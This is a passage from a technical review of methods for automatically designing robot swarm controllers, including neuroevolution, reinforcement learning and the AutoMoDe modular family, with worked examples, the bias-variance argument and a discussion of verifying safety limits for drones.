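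A no-fly zone is one such limit. Burns, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *A Case Study in Recovery of Drones using Discrete-Event Systems*, simulated ten drones patrolling the central cell of a five-by-five grid surrounded by a no-fly zone. If a drone loses track of its position, its recovery supervisor keeps a list of the cells it might be in and allows only moves that would be safe in every one of them. For example, a drone that could be in either of two cells on the northern edge may not fly north. The algorithm also detects when no route back is guaranteed to be safe.

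This evidence comes closer than an average score to what an approver of armed drones would need, but the guarantee covers only moves between cells, which a separate flight controller must carry out accurately. Burns and colleagues allowed only one drone to be lost at a time, and have not yet worked out how several could recover at once without colliding. They say the theory's practical use in swarm robotics is still largely unexplored.

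### Design patterns

A design pattern is a general solution to a recurring problem, which a programmer adapts to the case at hand. *A Design Pattern for Decentralised Decision Making* (Reina, Valentini and colleagues, 2015) offers one for missions in which a swarm must choose the best of several options, such as sites of different quality. For these missions, a designer can derive each robot's rule from the desired group behaviour, although this is impossible in general.

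The pattern is based on how honeybees choose a nest site. Each robot is either uncommitted or committed to one option. Four processes change this: an uncommitted robot discovers an option, a committed robot abandons its option, a committed robot recruits an uncommitted one, or a robot committed to one option makes a supporter of another give up its commitment. If *x*ᵢ is the share of the swarm committed to option *i* and *u* is the uncommitted share, then

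d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = γᵢ*u* − αᵢ*x*ᵢ + ρᵢ*x*ᵢ*u* − Σ σⱼ*x*ᵢ*x*ⱼ

where γ, α, ρ and σ are the rates of the four processes in the order given, and the sum covers all the other options *j*. The designer chooses rates that make the group behave as required, and multiplies each one by the length of a time step to get the probability that a robot uses.

In one example, Reina and colleagues wanted the whole swarm to agree on option A whenever option B's quality was at least 15% lower. They set abandonment to zero, inhibition to 1, discovery to γ = *kv* and recruitment to ρ = *hv*, where *v* is an option's quality. According to the equation, agreement on B is stable only if γ for A is smaller than γ + ρ for B. To rule this out, *k* must be greater than *h* × 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7*h*, so they chose *h* = 0.1 and *k* = 0.6. With a time step of 0.2 seconds, an uncommitted robot has a probability of 0.6 × 0.9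 × 0.2, or about 11%, of discovering an option of quality 0.9 at each step.

In simulation, the swarm chose correctly in at least 90% of runs when the options differed by more than 15%, for every group size tested except 10. The equation describes how a very large swarm behaves on average, but in a small swarm a few chance events can change the decision.

The pattern makes the group's decision predictable, assuming that every robot is equally likely to meet any other. This isn't automatically true of moving robots, so in a test with 500 of them, Reina and colleagues made the robots return regularly to a home area and exchange information only there. The forecasts remained accurate, but the simulated robots were points that could pass through one another, so the crowding that made forecasts less accurate in the two-spot mission could not occur.

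*Information Exchange Design Patterns for Robot Swarm Foraging* (Pitonakova, Crowder and Bullock, 2018) catalogues six patterns for foraging, in which robots search for worksites and work there or carry goods back to a base. Three patterns concern how robots share what they know. A robot can keep a worksite's location to itself, broadcast it to others, or store it in the surroundings, for example on an electronic tag. The other three concern where robots exchange information, which can be anywhere, near worksites, or at a central meeting place. Each entry describes when the pattern is suitable, which parameters can be adjusted, and how it is likely to affect the group. Broadcasting, for example, helps when worksites are hard to find, but can send robots to a site that others have already emptied.

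Pitonakova and colleagues tried some of the patterns on five e-puck robots, which had to collect 48 units of a virtual resource. Robots that did not share information finished in about 6 to 12 minutes. When errors in the position data made robots lose their worksites, broadcasting near worksites consistently saved time if the sites were at least 1.4 m from the base.

The catalogue gives a designer reasons to expect one design to beat another, but it provides no numerical forecast or assurance. Pitonakova and colleagues concede that browsing it may never be enough to identify the best patterns for a mission with certainty. They also advise choosing patterns with few parameters, because each additional parameter can lead to unwanted behaviour in the group.

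## Training a neural network controller

Neuroevolution starts from a score for the swarm's performance, whereas hand design starts from an idea of what each robot should do. A search algorithm sets the weights of a neural network, runs the swarm in simulation and keeps the weights that score well. Hasselmann and colleagues regard methods that search in this way as the only truly general approach to designing swarms, because they skip the step of deriving each robot's rules from the group behaviour.

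### One generation of EvoStick

EvoStick is a deliberately simple form of neuroevolution that researchers use as a baseline for other methods. It uses the 50-weight network described earlier, in which 25 inputs, including one constant, each connect to both wheels.

At every time step, the network multiplies each input by its weight for the left wheel, adds up the results and turns the sum into a speed. It does the same for the right wheel with the other 25 weights. Suppose the constant adds 2 to both sums, and an obstacle on the right produces a reading of 0.6 on a sensor whose weights are −4 for the left wheel and 1 for the right wheel. If all other readings are zero, the left sum is 2 − 2.4 = −0.4 and the right sum is 2 + 0.6 = 2.6. The right wheel spins faster, so the robot turns left, away from the obstacle.

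To find good weights, EvoStick begins with a random population of 100 networks and scores each one in simulation, with every robot in the swarm running the same network. It keeps the best 20 unchanged and makes 80 new networks by randomly altering copies of those 20. It then repeats the process with the new population.

This invented example follows a population of ten networks through one generation. The mission is homing, and the score is the number of robots on the patch. The networks score 3, 0, 7, 1, 4, 2, 9, 0, 5 and 3, an average of 3.4. The algorithm keeps the best fifth, the networks that scored 9 and 7, and replaces the other eight with altered copies of these two. If three of the weights in the better network are 2.1, −0.4 and 3.0, an altered copy might have 2.3, −0.4 and 2.2. Suppose the eight copies score 8, 11, 2, 9, 6, 7, 12 and 0. Most are no better than their parents, but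 the average of the new population is 7.1 if the two parents score the same as before. The networks that scored 12 and 11 are the next parents.

Hasselmann and colleagues allowed a budget of 200,000 simulated runs. With 100 networks, that is enough for 2,000 generations if each network gets one run per generation, or 200 generations if it gets ten. More runs give a fairer score, because a poor network can do well once if the robots happen to start near the patch. Designers also have to choose how to combine the scores from these runs. Scoring each network by its worst run favours networks that work every time, whereas an average hides an occasional very bad run.

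### What CMA-ES, xNES and NEAT change

EvoStick changes weights at random, without estimating which changes are likely to help. The covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy (CMA-ES) keeps a statistical description of good networks and draws new candidates from it. The description includes an average for each weight and a table of how the weights should vary together. If good networks tend to combine a high weight on one sensor with a low weight on another, new candidates will tend to do the same. For 50 weights, the table has 1,275 different entries.

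Exponential natural evolution strategies (xNES) work similarly, but derive all the updates from a single principle. In the version that Mason and Hauert used, each candidate is

*x* = *μ* + *σBz*

where *μ* is the centre of the search, *σ* the step size, *B* a matrix that shapes the spread, and *z* a list of random numbers. After ranking the candidates, the algorithm moves the centre by *ησB* Σ *u*ᵢ*z*ᵢ, where *η* is a learning rate and *u*ᵢ is larger for candidates with a better rank. Take a single weight with *μ* = 1, *σ* = 0.5 and *B* = 1, and two candidates with *z* = 1 and *z* = −1. Their weights are 1.5 and 0.5. If the first scores better and the ranks give *u* = 0.5 and −0.5, the sum is 1, and with *η* = 1 the centre moves from 1 to 1.5. Only the ranking counts, so it makes no difference whether the first candidate won narrowly or easily.

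NEAT, short for neuroevolution of augmenting topologies, changes the structure of the network as well as its weights. The search can start with no connections between inputs and outputs, then add connections and nodes. Some settings also allow recurrent connections, which feed a node's earlier output back into the network, giving the robot a memory. EvoStick's network has no recurrent connections, so it always responds to the same sensor readings with the same wheel speeds.

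A designer can also add a hidden layer, a row of nodes between the inputs and the wheels, so that the network can respond to combinations of readings, such as black floor together with many neighbours. Without this layer, each reading changes a wheel's sum by an amount that does not depend on the other readings. Hasselmann and colleagues used a layer of 14 nodes, one of them a constant. The 25 inputs connect to the other 13 nodes, and all 14 connect to both wheels, so the number of weights rises from 50 to 25 × 13 + 14 × 2 = 353. The table that CMA-ES maintains grows much faster, to 62,481 entries.

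Each method was run ten times on each of five missions, and the resulting controllers were tested in simulation and on 20 real e-pucks. None of the more advanced methods was appreciably better than EvoStick in either setting, and all performed much worse on the real robots than in simulation. A more advanced search or a larger network therefore brought no practical benefit for missions of this difficulty, although tasks that need memory might give a different result.

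### From three robots to ten boats

Neuroevolution is one of the oldest automatic methods in swarm robotics. Kuckling's review cites Trianni and Nolfi, who evolved a network without a hidden layer that synchronised the movements of three s-bots (small ground robots). The review lists this study as done in simulation, as most early studies were.

In *Evolution of Collective Behaviors for a Real Swarm of Aquatic Surface Robots* (2016), Duarte, Costa and colleagues used evolved controllers outside the laboratory. They built ten boats, each 60 cm long and costing about €300, which broadcast their GPS positions to one another every second. They used NEAT to evolve a separate controller for each of four tasks: travelling to a waypoint, spreading out, clustering and monitoring an area. They measured how one real boat moved and copied that motion in the simulator, without modelling the physics of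 water. They also added noise to the sensors, the motors and the simulated currents.

Each candidate's score was its average over ten simulated trials, with five to ten boats in varying starting positions. Duarte and colleagues repeated the whole search ten times per task, because separate searches are likely to produce different controllers. They tested the best three on the real boats in three trials each, and report performance similar to that in simulation. This was the first demonstration of evolved swarm control in an uncontrolled environment. However, GPS and radio helped considerably by giving each controller the distances to nearby boats and, in tasks with a waypoint, the direction to it.

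### Reinforcement learning

Evolution uses only the total score of a run. Most reinforcement learning algorithms use feedback from within the run and adjust the controller so that actions that led to a high reward become more likely. This can get more information from each run, but in a swarm it is often unclear which action led to the reward. A robot may reach the nest quickly because another robot moved out of its way ten seconds earlier.

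Kuckling lists an early experiment in which four real robots learned to forage using Q-learning, an algorithm that records how much reward to expect from each action in each situation. Later researchers replaced this record with a neural network. Díez and Aznar describe a 2021 study by Batra and colleagues, who trained drones in simulation to fly in formation without colliding, then transferred the controllers to several small real drones.

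In October 2026, Díez and Aznar combined reinforcement learning with evolution for robots that navigate by camera. They kept the reward but replaced the usual learning algorithm with an evolutionary search, which uses the total reward over a run as its score. At each step, a robot earns 5 points for driving forward and 0.5 for turning, and loses 1 for stopping and 10 for a collision.

A camera image has far too many numbers for such a search, so one network first compresses each 64 × 64 pixel image to 32 numbers. A second network, with one hidden layer and 3,704 weights, turns these into one of four commands: forward, left, right or stop. Evolution changes only the second network. It starts from a version trained on labelled images to avoid fixed obstacles, because robots controlled by networks with random weights would crash too soon to guide the search.

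The study compared CMA-ES with the cross-entropy method, a simpler, related algorithm that does not account for how weights vary together. Each search ran for 2,000 generations of 32 candidates. Each candidate got one run, which ended as soon as any of the four robots hit something. Each trained controller was then tested in 100 trials, in which the robots explored a simulated corridor with 22 sectors. For comparison, a conventional rule steered robots away from obstacles detected by a laser scanner.

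| Controller | Average sectors visited | Trials that covered all 22 | Average sectors if a collision stops a robot for good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy method | 20.38 | 55 | 11.48 |
| CMA-ES | 19.44 | 10 | 13.61 |
| Laser-scanner rule | 20.91 | 33 | Not reported |

Of the two evolved controllers, the cross-entropy controller drives forward more readily and covers more ground as long as robots can recover from collisions, but the CMA-ES controller, which turns more often, does better when they cannot. The choice of settings mattered more than the choice of algorithm. Averages ranged from 14.55 to 20.38 sectors across three settings of the cross-entropy method, while the two best controllers differed by only 0.94.

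This experiment, which used no real robots, does not settle whether evolution is better than reinforcement learning, because Díez and Aznar left out standard algorithms such as PPO. They argue that these algorithms would struggle with compressed images and no communication between robots, and so considered the comparison unfair. The design was semi-automatic in practice, since they adjusted the reward after trying alternatives. The robots spun on the spot when the reward for turning was larger, and tended to stand still when the penalty for stopping was smaller.

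Small robots may not have the memory for a neural network, or even for a full Q-learning table. In *Modular Reinforcement Learning For Cooperative Swarms* (May 2026), Shtossel and Kaminka point out that an e-puck2 has 192 KB of memory and some popular robots have 2 KB. A robot with eight sensors that each report only whether a neighbour is close can be in 2⁸ = 256 situations. If each sensor also reports which of eight ways the neighbour is heading, it has nine possible readings, and the number of situations rises to 9⁸, or about 43 million.

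They gave each sensor its own small learner, which reduces these numbers to 16 and 72. When a robot comes too close to another, each learner whose sensor detects a neighbour recommends one of eight directions, based on the rewards that followed its earlier choices. Each of the other learners recommends the direction its sensor faces, since that direction is clear. A fixed procedure called the council turns the recommendations into probabilities and uses them to draw a direction at random. The robots learn only how to avoid one another, while handwritten code controls how they search for items and carry them to the base.

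After twelve simulated hours of learning, swarms of 4 to 36 robots foraged for 20 minutes in three arenas. In the arena with a central base, the modular learners collected about as many items as a fixed avoidance rule. With two bases they did worse than the fixed rule, possibly because the same readings required different moves depending on which base the robot was heading for. The method uses much less memory than full reinforcement learning, but these simulations give little reason to prefer it to the fixed rule.

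### Rewarding robots for predicting their own sensors

All these methods need someone to write a score for the task. Kaiser and Hamann (2024), in *Innate Motivation for Robot Swarms by Minimizing Surprise*, use the same score for every task and let the behaviour emerge. Each robot has two networks. The actor controls its movements and the predictor forecasts its next sensor readings. The score is the average accuracy of the forecasts:

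*F* = (1/*TNR*) Σ (1 − |*p* − *s*|)

Here *p* is a forecast, *s* is the actual reading, and the sum covers all *T* time steps, *N* robots and *R* sensors. A forecast of 0.8 for a sensor that then reads 1 contributes 0.8. The two networks evolve as a pair, so an actor survives if its behaviour leads to readings that its predictor forecasts correctly. A pair can improve either by forecasting more accurately or by making the robots' surroundings easier to forecast.

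Kaiser and Hamann tried this off-line with 100 simulated agents on a square grid whose opposite edges join. Each agent has 14 sensors that detect whether a nearby cell is occupied, and at each step it moves one cell forward or turns. They ran the search for 100 generations with 50 pairs of networks, and scored each pair by the worst of ten runs.

The agents formed nine kinds of pattern, including clusters, lines, evenly spaced lattices and pairs. In a pair, two agents face each other and both keep trying to move forward. A similar stand-off makes the gathering controller of Gauci and colleagues fail, but here it scores well because nothing in front of either agent changes. Crowded grids mostly produced clusters, and emptier grids produced more pairs, lines and scattered agents.

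Median accuracy ranged from 0.71 to 0.93, depending on grid size. The higher figure comes from a 29 × 29 grid where agents fill only 12% of the cells, so always predicting "empty" would be right about 88% of the time if the agents were scattered at random. Random networks are a better baseline. The evolved pairs predicted more accurately than the best of 5,000 random pairs on every grid, and on the emptier grids a larger share of their agents joined the main pattern. But the mix of patterns differed significantly between evolved and random pairs on only two of the 20 grid sizes. Much of the variety therefore comes from the agents and the grid rather than from evolution.

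A designer who wants a particular pattern can fix some of the forecasts. When Kaiser and Hamann fixed the forecasts at "occupied" for the cells directly ahead of and behind each robot, the share of runs that ended in lines on a 20 × 20 grid rose from 25% to 90%. With all 14 forecasts fixed, every run produced lines, but fixing them all amounts to using an ordinary score for making lines.

The robots' ability to predict their own sensor readings does not let an observer predict what the swarm will do. In 20 searches with identical settings on a 15 × 15 grid, 11 produced separate clusters, three produced lines, and the other six produced three further patterns. Someone would have to run each finished controller to find out which pattern it produces. These results are all from simulation. Kaiser and Hamann also used the method on real robots, but they ran the evolution on the robots themselves.

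### Strategies a designer would be unlikely to write

Hasselmann and colleagues observed that evolved swarms in simulation often moved in orderly circles, most noticeably in the foraging and gate missions. A likely reason is that a network without memory can't store whether a robot has just visited a food source or the nest. A robot that circles through both completes a round trip on every lap without that information. A human designer would probably have started with two states, "look for food" and "go home", and not considered circular motion.

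In *Automatically designing robot swarms in environments populated by other robots*, Garzón Ramos and Birattari (2024) found another circular strategy in simulations of five "shepherd" robots and ten "sheep". The sheep ran a fixed program that the design methods could not inspect. In some trials the sheep fled from cyan lights, and the shepherds had to bring them together. The evolved network, which had 192 weights, made the shepherds shine cyan and circle close to the walls, driving the sheep towards the middle. Human designers given the same missions rarely used the lights.

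A modular method in the same study found similar strategies, so the network was not essential to this discovery. Both methods test thousands of controllers and keep those that score well, even if nobody had a reason to expect them to work. A network allows finer control of behaviour because it can combine all its sensor readings into any pair of wheel speeds, while a modular controller can only use the behaviours someone wrote for it. This freedom also lets a network exploit quirks of the simulator that are absent in real robots.

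### Why the weights do not explain the behaviour

EvoStick's network is small but hard to interpret, because no weight produces a particular behavior by itself. In the earlier example, weights of −4 and 1 turned the robot away from an obstacle, but only because the other readings were zero. Nearby robots or a patch of black floor could shift the two sums enough to turn it toward the obstacle.

Even the network's inputs can be hard to interpret. When an e-puck detects no neighbours, the software sets the neighbour vector to a length of 1, pointing straight ahead, which is the same vector that a robot at zero distance directly in front would produce. An engineer who found large weights on the forward part of this vector might conclude that the robot follows others, but the same weights also steer a robot that is alone. To tell the two cases apart, the engineer would have to consider other inputs,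 such as the number of neighbours and the obstacle readings at the front.

The homing arena has no lamp, so the 16 weights on the light sensors should have little or no effect on the score, and evolution can leave them at almost any value. They remain in the finished controller and begin to steer the robots if someone switches on a lamp. A reader can't tell from the list of numbers which weights these are and which ones brought the robots to the patch, and good scores in the arena without a lamp are no evidence of how the light-sensor weights will affect the robots when there is one.

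A hidden layer makes interpretation harder still, because its nodes respond to mixtures of readings that may not correspond to anything with a name. Reordering the 13 ordinary nodes in the larger network, along with their connections, also leaves the robot's behaviour unchanged. There are more than six billion possible orders, so two lists of 353 weights can look completely different and still describe the same controller.

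Unlike a controller written by hand, an evolved one comes with no record of what each part is for. Evolution keeps a weight because the whole network scored well, and that score also depends on the other weights, the simulated arena and the behaviour of the other robots.

Designers can still restrict what a network can command. Díez and Aznar's network can choose only four movements, so an engineer knows everything the robot can do at any moment, though not when it will do it. The controller in *Physics-Informed Modeling and Control of Emergent Behaviors in Robot Swarms* (2026) also does not set the wheel speeds directly, so an engineer can enforce limits in the software between the network and the motors. It was tested on eight real e-pucks and on up to 48 in simulation.

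## Assembling a controller from ready-made modules

Modular design restricts the controller much more tightly, because the search can only use behaviours that people wrote in advance. *AutoMoDe* (Francesca, Brambilla and colleagues, 2012) introduced the AutoMoDe family and its first member, Vanilla. *AutoMoDe-Chocolate* (Francesca, Brambilla and colleagues, 2015) kept Vanilla's modules but replaced its search algorithm with a better one. The resulting method, Chocolate, produced the controllers for Demo-Cho and the Swarm Mission Language.

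### Six behaviours and six conditions

Vanilla and Chocolate both produce a probabilistic finite-state machine. Each state runs one behaviour, and each transition has a condition that can switch the robot to another state. The twelve modules for the e-puck are:

| Type | Module | Effect | What the search can adjust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Exploration | Drives straight, and turns when an obstacle is ahead | Length of the turn |
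| Behaviour | Stop | Stands still | Nothing |
| Behaviour | Phototaxis | Drives towards a light | Nothing |
| Behaviour | Anti-phototaxis | Drives away from a light | Nothing |
| Behaviour | Attraction | Drives towards neighbouring robots | Strength |
| Behaviour | Repulsion | Drives away from neighbouring robots | Strength |
| Condition | Black floor | Can trigger on black | Probability |
| Condition | Grey floor | Can trigger on grey | Probability |
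| Condition | White floor | Can trigger on white | Probability |
| Condition | Neighbour count | Triggers more readily with many neighbours | Threshold and steepness |
| Condition | Inverted neighbour count | Triggers more readily with few neighbours | Threshold and steepness |
| Condition | Fixed probability | Can trigger at any time | Probability |

Every behaviour except stop also steers the robot around obstacles.

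The neighbour count is the least obvious of the conditions. Garzón Ramos and Birattari (2020), in *Automatic Design of Collective Behaviors for Robots*, give its probability of triggering as

*z*(*n*) = 1/(1 + e^(η(ξ − *n*)))

where *n* is the number of neighbours the robot detects, ξ is the threshold (0 to 10) and η the steepness (0 to 20). With ξ = 4 and η = 1, the probability is 12% with two neighbours, 50% with four and 88% with six. These figures apply to a single control step, and there are ten steps in a second. A robot that has two neighbours throughout therefore has a 72% chance of switching within one second, although 12% looks low on paper.

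A machine can have at most four states, with at most four outgoing transitions each. *Iterative improvement in the automatic modular design of robot swarms* (Kuckling, Stützle and Birattari, 2020) lists the other rules: there is exactly one starting state, no transition leads back to the state it came from, and every state must have an outgoing transition unless it is the only state. The same module can appear several times with different settings. A machine of the maximum size has four behaviours and 16 conditions. With six options for each, there are 6²⁰ combinations of modules, or about 3.7 million billion, not counting the choice of settings or of where each transition leads.

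### One machine, step by step

Francesca and colleagues illustrate the format with a two-state machine. The robot starts in the attraction state and switches to the stop state when the floor is black. Two transitions lead from stop back to attraction. One triggers with a probability of 0.25 at each step, and the other whenever the floor is grey.

At each step, the robot runs the behaviour of its current state and then checks the conditions on the transitions that leave it. If several conditions trigger at once, the program picks one of them at random. The new state takes effect at the next step. One possible run looks like this:

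| Step | Floor | State | Movement | Check at the end of the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Grey | Attraction | Drives towards neighbours | Floor is not black, so the robot stays in attraction |
| 2 | Black | Attraction | Drives towards neighbours | Floor is black, so it switches to stop |
| 3 | Black | Stop | None | The 0.25 chance does not come up, so it stays in stop |
| 4 | Black | Stop | None | The 0.25 chance comes up, so it switches to attraction |
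| 5 | Black | Attraction | Drives towards neighbours | Floor is black, so it switches to stop |

On black floor, this robot waits for four steps on average and then moves for one, covering up to 1.6 cm at its top speed of 16 cm per second. Robots that have reached a black patch therefore keep moving slowly towards one another. A robot that detects no neighbours drives straight ahead in the attraction state, so the first robot to arrive could cross a patch 60 cm wide and leave it after about 19 seconds. Someone who understood both behaviours and all three conditions could still miss this, because it results from how they are connected.

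### Choosing a machine by racing

Vanilla searches with F-race, an algorithm that avoids wasting simulated runs on poor candidates. F-race draws a set of random machines and runs them all on one test case at a time, each with its own starting positions. After each case, it uses the Friedman test, a statistical test, to compare the candidates' rankings across all the cases so far. It drops any candidate that is significantly worse than at least one other. The race ends when one candidate remains or the budget of runs is used up.

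Here is an invented race between four homing controllers. Each score is the number of robots on the patch, with the candidate's rank in brackets.

| Case | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 (1) | 13 (2) | 9 (3) | 6 (4) |
| 2 | 11 (2) | 10 (3) | 12 (1) | 4 (4) |
| 3 | 12 (2) | 14 (1) | 11 (3) | 5 (4) |
| 4 | 16 (1) | 12 (2) | 10 (3) | 7 (4) |
| Total of ranks | 6 | 8 | 10 | 16 |

For *n* cases and *k* candidates with rank totals *R*, the test computes

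12/(*nk*(*k* + 1)) × Σ*R*² − 3*n*(*k* + 1)

With four candidates, the result must exceed about 7.8 to be significant at the usual 5% level. After three cases it is only 5.8, so all four controllers stay, although D has come last every time. After the fourth case, the squares of the totals add up to 456, and the result is 0.15 × 456 − 60 = 8.4. A follow-up comparison then identifies which candidates are worse. In a common version, two totals must differ by about 5.2 here to count as different. D is ten behind A and drops out, while C is four behind and stays. If A, B and C finish in that order in the next three cases, C drops out after the seventh, but the evidence is still too weak to tell A and B apart.

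The test uses only the ranks, so margins do not affect the result. A controller that narrowly beats the other three in nine cases out of ten, but leaves every robot off the patch in the tenth, would still have the best rank total.

F-race can only pick the best of the machines it drew at the start. Chocolate uses Iterated F-race, which runs a series of races and, after each one, samples new machines that are likely to be close to the survivors. For instance, if a surviving machine has a transition with a probability of 0.25, a new candidate might have 0.3 there and be otherwise the same. Francesca and colleagues compared the two methods on five missions with 20 real e-pucks, and Chocolate did significantly better overall. The methods share their modules, simulator and budget of 200,000 runs, so the better search accounts for the difference.

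Other search methods can use the same modules. Kuckling and colleagues tried iterative improvement. This method starts from one machine and makes small random changes, such as moving a transition or replacing a behaviour, keeping each change only if the score rises. They found it a viable alternative and saw no sign that the search space was too rugged for it.

### The bias-variance argument

The case for modules rests on an idea from machine learning. When a model learns from a sample of data, its expected squared error on new data has three parts:

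error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is the error that remains on average because the model is too simple to represent the truth. Variance measures how much the fitted model would change if it had learned from a different sample. A flexible model tends to have low bias and high variance, because it can also fit accidental features of its sample. Francesca and colleagues regard the reality gap as another case of this problem, with the simulator in the role of the sample and the real world in the role of new data. Bozhinoski and Birattari likewise report the view that performance drops on real robots because the search has overfitted the controller to the conditions of the design. Laid out in steps, the argument is:

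1. The simulator gets some details wrong, such as the noise in a sensor or the response of a wheel.
2. The search keeps whatever raises the simulated score, including behaviour that works only because of those details.
3. The more finely a controller can adjust its responses, the more closely the search can fit it to the details.
4. Ready-made modules allow only coarse adjustments, so a modular controller can exploit fewer of them. In exchange, it has more bias, and the best machine that the modules can form may be worse than the best neural network.
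5. Modular controllers should therefore lose less on real robots. If the difference is large enough, they will end up ahead of networks that beat them in simulation.

A foraging controller that Garzón Ramos and Birattari obtained by neuroevolution shows how the second and third steps can happen. Its robots followed the walls clockwise to travel efficiently between a food source and the nest. This required a precise balance between the proximity sensors and the wheels. Noise in the real hardware disrupted that balance, and the real robots stuck to the walls and to one another.

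The comparison with machine learning is imperfect. More data normally reduces variance, but more runs in the same simulator repeat the same mistakes. It is also unclear how to measure the richness of a controller. The number of adjustable values is a poor measure, because EvoStick's network has 50 weights, while Habanero, a modular method for robots that leave artificial pheromone trails, has 105 parameters to tune, according to *Automatic design of stigmergy-based behaviours for robot swarms*. Richness depends on how finely the controller can link sensor readings to movements. Without an independent measure of that, one could call any controller that failed on real robots "too rich" afterwards, which would make the argument impossible to disprove.

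Modular methods differ from neuroevolution in more than richness. Vanilla, for example, uses a different search algorithm, F-race, which could have explained why it beat EvoStick. Francesca and colleagues tested this with FnnStick, which uses F-race to tune EvoStick's network. FnnStick did no better than EvoStick in gathering or foraging, either in simulation or on real robots, so F-race was not the source of Vanilla's advantage.

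Modules might also transfer well mainly because experts wrote sensible code for this particular robot, rather than because modules reduce the range of possible controllers. This explanation is harder to rule out. Mendiburu's (2019) doctoral thesis on keeping robots at set distances, *Comportamento coletivo de enxames de robôs com restrições de distâncias*, offers some evidence. Mendiburu gave the same handwritten behaviour to a modular method and to a neural network, and only the modular method kept the swarm together. Expert code was therefore not enough by itself, but Mendiburu tested only one behaviour, and the result concerns whether the swarm held together, not how much performance it lost between simulation and reality. A more direct test would restrict the controller equally tightly without using handwritten behaviours. Nata, a later method in the same family, comes closer to this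 by using a search to produce the behaviours.

The argument would be refuted if, over many missions, modular controllers lost as much performance on real robots as networks with similar simulated scores, or if restricting a controller made no difference to this loss. One bad mission would not refute it, because the claim is about averages. Francesca and colleagues reported one such mission, in which the robots had to form a connected network covering as much ground as possible. Vanilla performed much worse on the real robots than in simulation, and EvoStick beat it. The mission depends on measuring the distance between robots, which the e-puck does imprecisely, and a module that relies on a badly modelled sensor can fail just as a network can.

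### New abilities need new modules

A method in the AutoMoDe family consists of a set of modules, a structure for combining them and a search algorithm, as *Concurrent design of control software and configuration of hardware for robot swarms* explains. Changing any of the three creates a new member. Chocolate changed the search, and Maple, the subject of *Automatic modular design of robot swarms using behavior trees*, changed the structure. Waffle kept Chocolate's modules but also chooses the robots' hardware and how many of them to use. Members that gave the robots new abilities needed people to write more modules:

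| Method | New ability | What people wrote or changed |
|---|---|---|
| Gianduja | Sending and receiving a message | Two new behaviours, two new conditions, and a message setting in each of the six old behaviours |
| TuttiFrutti | Showing and detecting colours | Two new behaviours, one new condition, and a colour setting in four old behaviours |
| Mate | Keeping set distances between robots | One new behaviour |

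Hasselmann and Birattari (2020), in *Modular automatic design of collective behaviors for robots*, created Gianduja for missions that Chocolate handles poorly because its robots cannot communicate. Each robot can broadcast a single message with no preset meaning, and the search decides when robots send it and how they respond. In one mission, a robot had to find a white spot just 20 cm wide, after which the whole swarm had to stop. Chocolate's robots could not report the discovery, and mostly moved about until the walls stopped them. In one controller that Gianduja designed, the robots explore until they either reach white floor or receive the message, then stop and broadcast it. The search thus produced a message that means "I found the white spot" to the sender and "stop" to the receiver, without anyone programming that meaning.

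Garzón Ramos and Birattari designed TuttiFrutti for a version of the e-puck with coloured lights and a camera that sees in all directions. TuttiFrutti's new modules make a robot approach a colour, avoid it, or change state on seeing it. It leaves out the two light-seeking behaviours because the coloured lights interfere with the sensors they need. In a similar stopping mission, the signal was a wall turning green. One controller made the robots spread out with their lights off. When a robot saw a green wall or a yellow robot, it stopped and turned its own lights yellow, so the signal spread through the swarm. Garzón Ramos and Birattari later adapted these modules for Pistacchio, the modular method in their shepherding experiments, and added a circling behaviour.

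Mate has the shortest entry in the table, but even one module can take a lot of work to develop. Earlier members of the family could make robots approach or avoid one another, but had no module for keeping a particular distance, according to IRIDIA's *Supplementary Information*. Mendiburu developed this behaviour for a doctoral thesis, using a theory in which neighbouring robots exert imaginary forces on one another. This involved choosing a formula for the forces, working out its limitations, and changing the motor control software so that it could regulate forward speed and turning separately. Mendiburu, Garzón Ramos and colleagues (2022) then tested Mate with the finished module on three missions with 20 e-pucks, in *AutoMoDe-Mate*. Overall, it did significantly better than Chocolate and a method based on neuroevolution.

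People do this work once per ability rather than once per mission, which fits the purpose of automatic design. But someone must foresee which abilities future missions will need. If Fiorella's next customer wants the robots to stand exactly 30 cm apart and her method has no module for distances, more computing time is unlikely to help.

Each new module also widens the range of possible controllers, which should increase the performance lost on real robots if the bias-variance argument is right. Hasselmann and Birattari found this in a gathering mission, where Gianduja beat Chocolate in simulation but only matched it in reality. They suggest that the robots could not determine precisely enough where messages came from. In the stopping mission, however, Chocolate lost more performance than Gianduja.

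Garzón Ramos and Birattari estimate that TuttiFrutti's search space is 256 times as large as Chocolate's, because each of four states has four possible light settings. Also counting the seventh condition by the same method raises the figure to about 3,000. They found no sign that the larger space hindered the search, but TuttiFrutti's performance dropped significantly on the real robots in all three missions. Their study did not include Chocolate, so it cannot show whether the new modules made the drop larger.

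### Whether the modules are verified

The studies that introduced Chocolate, Gianduja and TuttiFrutti report no formal verification, meaning a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. According to *On Using Simulation to Predict the Performance of Robot Swarms*, a human designer conceived Vanilla's modules by hand, once and for all, without a particular mission in mind. The evidence that the modules work comes from experiments with complete controllers. The rules for a valid machine do not replace a formal proof, because they only ensure that it has, for example, exactly one starting state and no more than four states in total.

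Some modules would be hard to prove safe even on their own. The e-puck's proximity sensors detect nothing beyond 3 cm, and two robots driving straight at each other at top speed close that gap in 0.09 seconds, which is less than one control step. No obstacle-avoidance routine that relies on these sensors can therefore guarantee that the robots will never touch.

A controller can fail even if every module works exactly as described. In the two-state machine described earlier, the stop behaviour always holds the robot still, but the robot never stays in that state for long, so it can creep off the patch. A robot that does stay put can block others, and testing a single robot would not reveal this.

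Hasselmann and Birattari saw a complete controller fail in this way when they tested extended versions of Gianduja with up to seven different messages. In the mission, a stationary robot broadcast one of two messages to tell the swarm whether to gather on a black spot or a white one. In simulation, the robots gathered on the spots but split evenly between them, whatever the message. One of the state machines made the robots explore and then stop on either colour. Its modules worked, but the search had not found a useful way to combine them. Hasselmann and Birattari suspect that the machines had too few states and transitions, that the runs were too short, and that the robots needed a memory.

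Some guarantees that hold for each module also hold for the assembled controller. If every behaviour, starting from any permitted situation, keeps the robot within a limit for the next control step, the controller can switch between behaviours in any order without breaking that limit. A cap on wheel speed works this way, and so could a boundary that a robot must not cross, provided that nothing pushes it over. The boundary cannot be guaranteed with the e-puck modules because the robot does not know its position. For armed drones that must stay inside an assigned area, the designers would have to give every behaviour reliable position data and prove that each behaviour respects the boundary, including at the drone's highest speed.

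## Having a language model write the controller

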